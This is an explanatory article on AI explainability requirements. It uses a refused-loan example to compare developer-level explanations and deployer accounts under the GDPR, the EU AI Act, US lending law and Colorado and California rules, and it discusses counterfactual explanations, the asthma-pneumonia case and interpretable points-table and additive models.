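# Explainability requirements for trustworthy AI: what developers and deployers must be able to explain

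## What an explanation requirement asks, and of whom

An explainability requirement is a legal or voluntary rule that obliges someone to explain something about an artificial intelligence (AI) system to someone else. Such rules exist because many AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and often not even the engineers can tell from the finished system why a given input leads to a given output. Banks, employers, hospitals and public authorities use these systems in decisions about people. The rules differ in whom they bind, who may ask for an explanation and, most of all, what counts as one, so two companies can both call a system "explainable" and mean largely unrelated things.

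### One refused loan, four questions

Suppose a bank buys a model from a software vendor to screen loan applications. The model approves a loan only if the applicant's income is at least 50 and savings are at least 10, both in thousands. It rejects an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 4. The vendor is the *developer*, which builds an AI system or model and supplies it to others (the term in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is "provider"). The bank is the *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The applicant is the *affected person*, about whom the bank decides with the system's help. Real scoring models weigh many more inputs, and few have a rule that fits into a sentence, but the simple rule here lets anyone check a proposed explanation against what the model did.

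People can ask at least four different things about the refusal. An engineer at the vendor, or a regulator who must judge whether the model is fit for lending, wants to know how the system works in general. The answer consists of the two thresholds and where they came from, without reference to any individual applicant. For example, it might include which past loans the vendor studied and how often borrowers on either side of each threshold repaid.

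The applicant and the bank employee who has to write the letter are more likely to ask why the system produced this output. Here the answer is that the applicant's income of 40 is below 50 and their savings of 4 are below 10. Even this simple explanation is easy to get wrong. An applicant who is told only that their income was too low, and who returns a year later with an income of 50 and savings still at 4, will be refused again. Applicants often want the reason so that they can act on it. A business manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, describes the right to explanation as often the precondition for claiming compensation or going to court.

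Another thing to explain is the part the output played in the decision. If the bank sends out every refusal automatically, the output is the decision. If a loan officer reads the output alongside the applicant's file and may overrule it, the decision can rest on factors that were not in the model. Only the bank can say which of these happened, because the vendor cannot know and even a perfect account of the model's thresholds would not show it.

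Finally, someone has to ask how the bank would notice harm from the system, stop it and keep it from recurring. Suppose that after a software update, the bank's database starts sending the model a savings figure of 0 for every applicant who saves with a different bank. The model still applies its rule correctly, and "savings below 10" accurately explains each refusal, but some of the refusals are wrong. Regulators and the bank's managers ask whether anyone monitors the refusal rate, who has the authority to suspend the model, and what happens to the applicants it has already refused. Applicants have as much at stake, but they can hardly tell from a single letter that there is anything to ask.

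These questions call for two kinds of answer. A *developer-level explanation* describes how a system was built and how it turns inputs into outputs. It covers both the system's general workings and individual outputs, even when the bank passes the explanation on. An *application-level account* describes how a system's undesirable effects in use are detected, stopped and prevented from recurring. Neither can replace the other. The faulty database shows why a developer-level explanation is not enough, and a bank that is excellent at detecting problems may still be unable to tell an applicant what to change. The output's role in the decision belongs to neither category because it is a fact about the bank's procedure, but anyone investigating a failure will soon need to know it.

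### Transparency, interpretability, traceability and trust

Writers on explainable AI use its main terms loosely, and often interchangeably. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an introduction on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes them. *Transparency* means that users can get information about a system's inner workings. *Interpretability* means that they can easily understand how input data lead to particular outcomes. If a company publishes all the billions of numbers inside a neural network, the network becomes transparent but stays as hard to understand as before. *Traceability* means that someone can reconstruct afterwards how a decision was made. If a bank logs the inputs, the model version and the loan officer's name for each loan decision, an auditor can discover that a savings figure was 0 when it should have been 12.

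Unlike these, an *explanation* is something one party gives another in answer to a question. Its usefulness depends on the recipient. According to the same introduction, what a data scientist finds clear may confuse a judge. An explanation can also be false. A *faithful* explanation matches what the model did, but many explanations only sound plausible.

Explanations of a model's behaviour come from a few sources. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, as with a short points table or the bank's two thresholds. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method run after the model has given its output, such as one that scores each input's contribution to the result. *Chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, and readers tend to take it for a record of how the model reached that answer.

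Trust is the usual reason for wanting AI systems to be explainable. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) treats trust as an attitude that a person holds and trustworthiness as a property of a system. It defines a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if the system works properly there and the person would be justified in believing so. People can trust an untrustworthy system, as when a judge relies heavily on a racist risk-assessment tool, or distrust a trustworthy one, as when an elderly driver refuses to follow a navigation system that has never been wrong. *Warranted trust* is reliance on a system that is justified by how the system actually performs.

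A good explanation can therefore leave trust unchanged or lower it. Kästner and colleagues give three reasons: the person may already trust the system completely, the explanation may reveal a fault, or the person may be unable to understand it. If an explanation of the refused loans revealed the database error, applicants would rightly trust the bank's system less. A requirement should not aim to increase trust regardless of what the system is like.

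The second half of the definition also affects what different people are owed. A new cancer-detection system may be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it, even though it works equally well for both. Kästner and colleagues argue, on theoretical rather than experimental grounds, that accurate explanations will often supply the missing justification. Their argument allows for other kinds of justification. A long record of correct diagnoses might serve the oncologist just as well, and much of the disagreement among people who write about explanation requirements is over whether it would.

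### From "why" answers to the AI Act

The demand that computer programs explain their advice is about fifty years old. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) to advise doctors on bacterial infections. When MYCIN requested a laboratory result, the doctor could type "why", and the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. These answers were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the program displayed the same rules it ran on, but they explained little. William Clancey, who later tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, pointed out that the rule against giving tetracycline to young children does not include the reason for it, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. Similarly, the rule in the bank's model explains the refusal but not why the savings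 threshold is 10.

Legal requirements to explain decisions began in lending. The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and amended it two years later to require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Both laws start from a decision about an individual.

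The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission had appointed, widened the subject. The guidelines, which are not binding, name "explicability" as one of four ethical principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness. Under transparency, they call for traceability, explainability, and honest communication about what a system can do. Explanations should suit the recipient, whether layperson, regulator or researcher, and should also cover how far a system shapes an organisation's decisions and why the organisation uses it. The guidelines acknowledge that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such "black boxes" they propose other measures, such as traceability, auditability and openness about the system's capabilities, and the degree of explanation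 needed depends on how serious a wrong output would be. A system can therefore count as trustworthy under the guidelines without a full account of its outputs.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Jonathon Phillips and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes a narrower approach. Its first principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The second requires that the intended recipient can understand them, and the third, explanation accuracy, requires that they correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The fourth, knowledge limits, requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output. Separating the first three is useful because an explanation can meet the first two and fail the third. For example,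 a bank's letter could give the applicant's postcode as the reason for refusing a loan, which the applicant would understand, even though the loan model doesn't use postcodes. Knowledge limits come closest to preventing harm, but the principle still concerns the system's own behaviour, and none of the four covers what the bank does after something has gone wrong.

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains duties of both kinds. Under Article 86, in the European Commission's consolidated text, an affected person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights. Other duties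 apply to *high-risk systems*, which are those in uses that the Act regulates strictly. The bank's model is one of them because Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, with an exception for fraud detection, as the trade body Leaseurope notes. The developer of a high-risk system must monitor how it performs after sale (Article 72) and report *serious incidents* (Article 73), which are malfunctions or events that lead to death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights.

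### When the AI Act's duties apply

Most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and a year later for systems built into products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widely known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

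The same regulation strengthened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, which can now order companies to provide access to their systems and "explanations relating to" them. Its remit covers systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms. It would not normally cover a specialised credit model from a small vendor.

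On a literal reading, Articles 72 (monitoring), 73 (incident reports) and 86 (the right to explanation) have applied since the Act's general date, 2 August 2026. They are in Chapter IX, and Article 113, which sets the timetable, applies the two new dates only to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections cover the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the duties of providers and deployers. The law firm White & Case also notes, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, that the deferral stops at Chapter III. For systems built into products, the change brought two of the duties forward. The original Article 113 delayed the obligations that go with product classification until August 2027, and the new wording no longer delays those outside Chapter III. A legislative tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk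 AI systems"*, accordingly lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable to many such systems from 2 August 2026.

Two other provisions remove most of the effect. All three articles concern "high-risk" systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are also postponed. Article 111(2), which the European Union rewrote in the same regulation, limits the articles further. Apart from the prohibitions, the Act applies to the companies behind a high-risk system that was on the market before the Chapter III date only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Every stand-alone system in use today will have been on the market before that date, 2 December 2027. Read literally, the provision means that the vendor and the bank have no duties under Articles 72, 73 and 86 until then, and none afterwards unless the vendor changes the design significantly. Only systems meant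 for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

The Commission appears to work from a similar assumption. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency rules and AI literacy for enforcement from August 2026, and places the rules for Annex III systems in December 2027. Guidance is also late. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission consulted on draft guidance for incident reports in September 2025 but had not published a final version by the summer of 2026. Its guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027. A court could read Article 111(2) more narrowly, but an applicant whom the bank refuses today would do better to start from the GDPR than to count on Article 86.

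## The view that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

Many lawyers and philosophers hold that an organisation that refuses someone a loan, a job or a benefit owes that person its reasons, however accurate its system is on average. Accuracy protects applicants as a group, but it does little for an applicant whose savings the bank mistakenly recorded as zero. If the refusal letter mentioned that figure, the applicant could clear up the mistake with one phone call.

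Reasons also let people object to a decision that contains no mistake. A lender's model might mark applicants down for their postcode, and nobody can argue that this is unfair without knowing that the lender does it. People also need reasons so that they can plan. The applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 4 could look for a better-paid job, save for two years or give up on the loan, but a refusal without reasons doesn't help them choose.

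In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations. Vredenburgh bases this right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and further them within an institution. Before a decision, people need to know the rules well enough to act on them. Afterwards, they need to hold someone to account if the rules were bad or an official misapplied them. Opaque systems prevent both, so Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe people a causal explanation of how the rules led to the decision and a normative explanation of why those rules are appropriate. A bank that reveals only its savings threshold, for example, has given the causal explanation but not the normative one.

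Lenders object that people will game any rule they know. An applicant could borrow 6 from a relative, show the bank a balance of 10 and return the money the next day. The objection is fair for savings but weaker for income, which is harder to fake. Someone who actually raises their income to 50 has become the kind of borrower the bank wants. Vendors worry that explaining a model to every refused applicant would give away a product that took years to build.

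### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way to address the vendors' worry. A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision, and the bank can provide one without disclosing the model. It should help people understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a different result next time.

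To find a counterfactual, software searches for the smallest change that produces the desired output. If *x* is the applicant's data, *f* the model and *y′* the desired output, it looks for the altered data *x′* that solve

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises any *x′* that the model would still refuse, and raising λ makes that penalty as heavy as necessary. The second term, *d*, measures how far *x′* is from the applicant's real data. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend dividing each change by the amount that input typically varies, then adding up the results. Suppose incomes typically vary by 10 and savings by 3. Raising the applicant's income by 10 to 50 and savings by 6 to 10 gives a distance of 10/10 + 6/3 = 3, and no other combination that the model approves is closer. The bank could write, "We would have approved your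 loan if your income had been 50 and your savings 10."

Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination. If changing only an applicant's race would reverse the refusal, the model depends on race, although failing to find such a case does not prove that the model is independent of race. The method's main limitation is that it describes only one case, so the applicant learns nothing about how the model treats other people. With complex models, the software may also offer several different counterfactuals for the same refusal.

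### The dispute over the GDPR

Wachter and Mittelstadt presented counterfactuals partly as something companies could offer voluntarily, because they did not think EU law required explanations of individual decisions. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman had written in 2016 that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*.

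They argued from the regulation's text. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding introduction. The European Parliament had wanted it in the binding articles, but the negotiators left it out. Articles 13 and 14 require "meaningful information about the logic involved", but a company must provide this around the time it obtains the data, usually before it has decided anything, so the information can only describe the system in general. Article 15, the right of access, uses the same words. On this reading, the bank could describe its model in outline without mentioning the applicant's 40 or 4.

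Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, usually someone without technical training, and must at least enable that person to use their other rights. These include the right to contest an automated decision, which is hard to do without knowing the grounds for it. In *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019), Margot Kaminski argued that the dispute over a single phrase had distracted people from the rest of the regulation. She read the GDPR together with its recitals and the regulators' guidelines, and concluded that it gives individuals enough information to contest decisions and also places duties on companies, such as impact assessments, that apply even if no one complains.

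National courts were divided too. Łukasz Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the weights a system gives each factor across all cases. Such weights can mislead, because a poor credit history may decide a particular refusal even if income counts for half of the score in general.

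### What the EU's highest court decided

Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) of the GDPR have settled most of this dispute. Article 22 forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people subject to such decisions request the disputed "meaningful information".

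The first ruling, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned who makes the decision when a bank uses a score bought from another company. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the decisions. The German court hearing the case saw that, if so, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it did not have the information.

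The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse a consumer with an insufficient score in almost all cases, which met that test. Article 22 probably does not apply if a loan officer studies each file and often departs from the model, but if the officer confirms nearly every refusal, the CJEU's reasoning suggests that the decision is in effect automated.

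The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what the applicant can then ask for. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency challenged the order in court, pleading trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and after the judgment it added nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to enforce it on the ground that the agency had already explained enough.

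CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the agency's answer. She had good reason to check, because the information the agency had given her showed very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month.

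The CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The judges reached this conclusion partly by comparing translations. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require useful information, the Spanish and Polish versions require important information, and the English "meaningful" can suggest both intelligibility and value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, but they gave more weight to the purpose of the right, since people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

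Handing over the algorithm or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But a company cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is complex. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is very close to what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. The court gave this as an example, and companies may explain in other ways.

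If the company believes an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. However, it did not adopt the expert's list. An explanation must match what the system did, and Dun & Bradstreet must account for the discrepancy in CK's case, but applicants do not automatically receive the material they would need to check an explanation themselves.

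Regulators have also begun to impose heavy fines under Article 22. In August 2026 the French data protection authority announced in *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026) that its Dutch counterpart had fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. According to the same summary, Uber has ended the violations but has appealed against the fine. In a news report carried by Euronext, the company denied ever having automated permanent deactivations. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, had complained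 on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, six years before the fine, so the right is slow to enforce. Uber was also fined for automating the decisions and giving drivers too little general information, rather than for explaining a particular decision badly.

### Newer EU rights for borrowers

Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which national laws have had to apply since 20 November 2026, gives consumers a more specific right to human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. As Górski points out, the processing only has to be "involved", which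 is a much lower threshold than the GDPR's. If a loan officer exercises their own judgment, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to the decision, but the applicant can still ask for an explanation under the directive.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output. It is unlikely to help anyone before December 2027, and it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it is "not applicable" to credit scoring because the directive takes its place. That may go slightly too far. The directive does not cover mortgages, for instance, and it focuses on the assessment, while Article 86 requires the deployer to explain "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 will probably matter most where no more specific law exists, such as when an employer rejects a candidate after looking at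 a software-generated ranking.

### Specific reasons in US lending law

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but its rule for lenders is older than any of these and in some ways stricter. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the required score. The rule applies even if the decision was not fully automated.

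The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If a scoring system marked someone down for the age of their car, the letter has to mention it even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. One accepted method is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, according to the commentary. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter can list income and savings without giving either threshold.

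Machine learning made this duty harder to fulfil. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that a lender cannot excuse a failure to give specific reasons by claiming that its model is too complex or opaque. A second circular in 2023 warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on a standard form if it was not the real one. The CFPB withdrew these official interpretations in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute and Regulation B stayed in force, and neither contains an exception for complex models.

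### Colorado and California

Colorado's legislature has moved away from requiring deployers to give reasons. Its 2024 AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, required a deployer to disclose "the principal reason or reasons" for an unfavourable decision, including how, and how much, the system contributed, along with the types and sources of data. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Within 30 days of the decision, the deployer must provide "a plain language description of the consequential decision" and of the role the system played. On request, the person can learn the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data that it used, as far as the developer has passed these on.

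The new wording lets a deployer explain how it used a system without explaining why the person was rejected. An employer could write that software ranked the candidates and a manager interviewed only the top twenty, without saying why this candidate ranked lower. The act mentions "the principal factors used to generate the output", but only requires that a human reviewer be able to understand them. The candidate can ask for such a review "to the extent commercially reasonable" and can have wrong data corrected, though not opinions, predictions or scores. The state's attorney general must issue rules on the content of these notices by 1 January 2027, and those rules could require deployers to say more about the reasons for a decision.

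Borrowers lose less because the federal duty still applies to them. A lender can satisfy both laws with a single letter, for example by adding a sentence about the model to the federal list of reasons. The bigger difference from Europe is that a Colorado deployer can withhold a trade secret if it tells the person it has done so, whereas under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the company must submit the material to an authority or a court. People in Colorado also cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix the problem first.

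California's access right also binds companies from 1 January 2027. It comes from regulations that the California Privacy Protection Agency completed in September 2025, and it is closer to the GDPR. A person can ask why a business used an automated system on them, what logic produced the output, and how the business used that output in its decision. The right covers only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, so it would not apply if a loan officer had real authority over the outcome. It would also rarely help the bank's applicant, because the underlying privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the federal financial-privacy law, which includes most of what a bank collects for a personal loan. It would be more useful to someone applying for a job at the same bank.

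For the applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 4, the laws lead to quite different letters:

| Law | When the duty arises | What the bank must tell the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | On request, if the model makes or largely determines the decision | That it used income and savings, and how; for example, that 50 and 10 would have led to approval |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | On request, if automated processing played any part | How it assessed creditworthiness, including the model's logic and risks and its effect on the refusal |
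| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, probably not before December 2027 and perhaps never for consumer loans | What role the model had in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | After every refusal, in the notice or on request | That income and savings were too low, without the thresholds |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Within 30 days of a refusal that the model materially influenced, from 2027 | That it refused the loan and what role the model played; on request, the model's name and the kinds of data used |
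| California privacy regulations | On request, from 2027 | Usually nothing, because of the exemption for financial data |

### Explanation or justification

Górski supports the right to an explanation but thinks the usual way of fulfilling it doesn't give people what they need. Explanation methods grew out of developers' need to find faults in their own models. They produce statements such as "age contributed 40% towards the rejection", and a bank that copies these into its letters may formally comply with the law without telling the customer anything useful. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". The customer needs a justification, meaning the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, joined by an argument that the customer and a supervisor can follow.

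The argument borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to give reasons grounded in law, not to report which neurons fired, and they judge the decision by those reasons. Górski also compares a credit score to expert testimony. A judge may follow an expert in nearly every case but cannot just write that the expert has decided, and a bank that relies on a score should not be able to just say that the score decided. This view is consistent with the guidelines that EU regulators have endorsed, under which a company should explain why it considers certain categories of data relevant.

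Górski is right that a list of factors is incomplete, because it leaves out the reasons for the rule itself, which Vredenburgh also demands. But a justification alone has a serious weakness, because the bank can write one without looking at what the model did. A judge's reasons can be tested on appeal, and a higher court can overturn the judgment if they fail. If a bank gives respectable reasons for a refusal that the model based on something else, such as the applicant's age, the applicant will contest the wrong thing. In Górski's own example, a counterfactual explanation reveals that the bank would have approved an applicant of 50 or younger, which a well-written policy statement could hide. The risk grows if language models write the letters. Górski is exploring this possibility but acknowledges that such models can present false information as fact.

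Górski's conclusion allows for this, since the broad right that the paper defends includes a technical explanation as well as a legal justification. But the bank has to establish what the model did before it can defend the result. The bank could write to the applicant whose savings of 12 reached the model as 0, saying that it requires savings of 10 because borrowers with less have more often failed to repay, and that this applicant did not meet the requirement. The policy is sensible and the argument is valid, but the applicant will discover the mistake only if the letter also includes the savings figure the model used.

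## The view that developers must understand their own models

Many computer scientists hold that whoever builds a system must know why it works before anyone relies on it, because some errors can only be found by examining the model. An applicant who is refused can spot a wrong savings figure in the letter explaining the decision, but can't spot a bad rule that the model applies to everyone. The developer is best placed to find such a rule.

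Their case starts from the limits of testing. Developers usually hold back part of their historical data during training and then check how well the model predicts those cases. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training data, but not an error that runs through all the records, because the held-back cases contain the same error and a model that has learned it scores better. Tests also cover only the situations that someone thought to include. The loan vendor could test its model on ten thousand past applications and never find out what happens when a savings figure of 0 means "unknown". An engineer who can read the savings threshold can foresee that problem without seeing such a case.

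Some aims are hard to test for. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that developers can measure accuracy but often cannot fully quantify criteria such as safety or non-discrimination.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example comes from a US research project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much older method that adds up weighted inputs. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and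 1 is perfect.)

Another program in the project learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its output, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account of the project, the researchers took the rule to the doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the model would have sent home patients whom prompt admission had been saving. No test on the hospitals' records could have revealed this danger, because the asthmatic patients in the held-back records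 had survived too.

The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as removing asthma from the inputs. They still decided not to use one because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one number.

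Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The original project had missed both of these patterns. An oddly shaped curve for heart rate led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever prepared the records had entered every normal rate as 0.

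Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana notes that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, which needs to know how patients fare with the care they actually receive. The model needs repair before a hospital uses it to choose treatment, although its test score would be the same in both cases.

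The story is slightly weaker evidence than people who retell it tend to suggest. The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern because simpler methods had, but they could not inspect the networks to confirm it. A readable model also helps only if a reader recognises the mistake. Anyone with medical training would question the asthma rule, but they could easily overlook a slightly lower risk for people with past chest pain.

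### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The pneumonia researchers gave up accuracy to get a model they could read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers rarely have to make that trade. She wants high-stakes decisions to rest on interpretable models instead of opaque ones with explanations attached. She also counts a model as a "black box" if its owner keeps it secret, however simple it is.

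Part of the argument is that an explanation of a black box can be unreliable, because it is typically a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

Rudin's other objections come from practice, especially from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. The tool also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff get 1% of them wrong, more than half of all forms will contain at least one mistake, and because the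 formula is secret, it is hard for a defendant to show that the mistake mattered.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document them but lets developers choose the type of model, so it imposes neither rule. Companies have a reason to prefer having that choice, since it is hard to charge for every use of a short, simple formula.

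### How a readable model computes a score

One of Rudin's examples does fit on a card. It is a points table that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison:

| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

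Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, gets 1 + 1 = 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record gets 1 − 1 = 0 points and a risk of 26.9%. If a clerk typed 5 arrests instead of 3, the younger person's risk would rise to 88.1%, and a defence lawyer could find the mistake by checking the score by hand.

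The table looks like something a committee wrote, but software chose both the facts and the points. Methods of this kind look for the model *f* that solves

$$\min_{f}\;\Big(\text{share of past cases } f \text{ gets wrong}\;+\;\lambda\times\text{size of } f\Big)$$

If λ is 0.01, the software adds another line only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. For points tables, the size is the number of lines, and the points must be whole numbers between −10 and 10. Instead of the share of errors, the software uses a related measure that scores the predicted probabilities. The search is computationally hard, but it now takes minutes for a moderate number of inputs.

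A points table can treat age only in a few steps. An *additive model*, the type that Caruana and colleagues used, gives each input its own curve and adds up the values:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *p* is the probability of death, β₀ is a starting value that reflects the average patient, and each *f*ⱼ is a curve that someone can print and inspect. The last sum covers selected pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and someone can plot each pair as a heat map. The pneumonia model used 46 inputs and 10 pairs.

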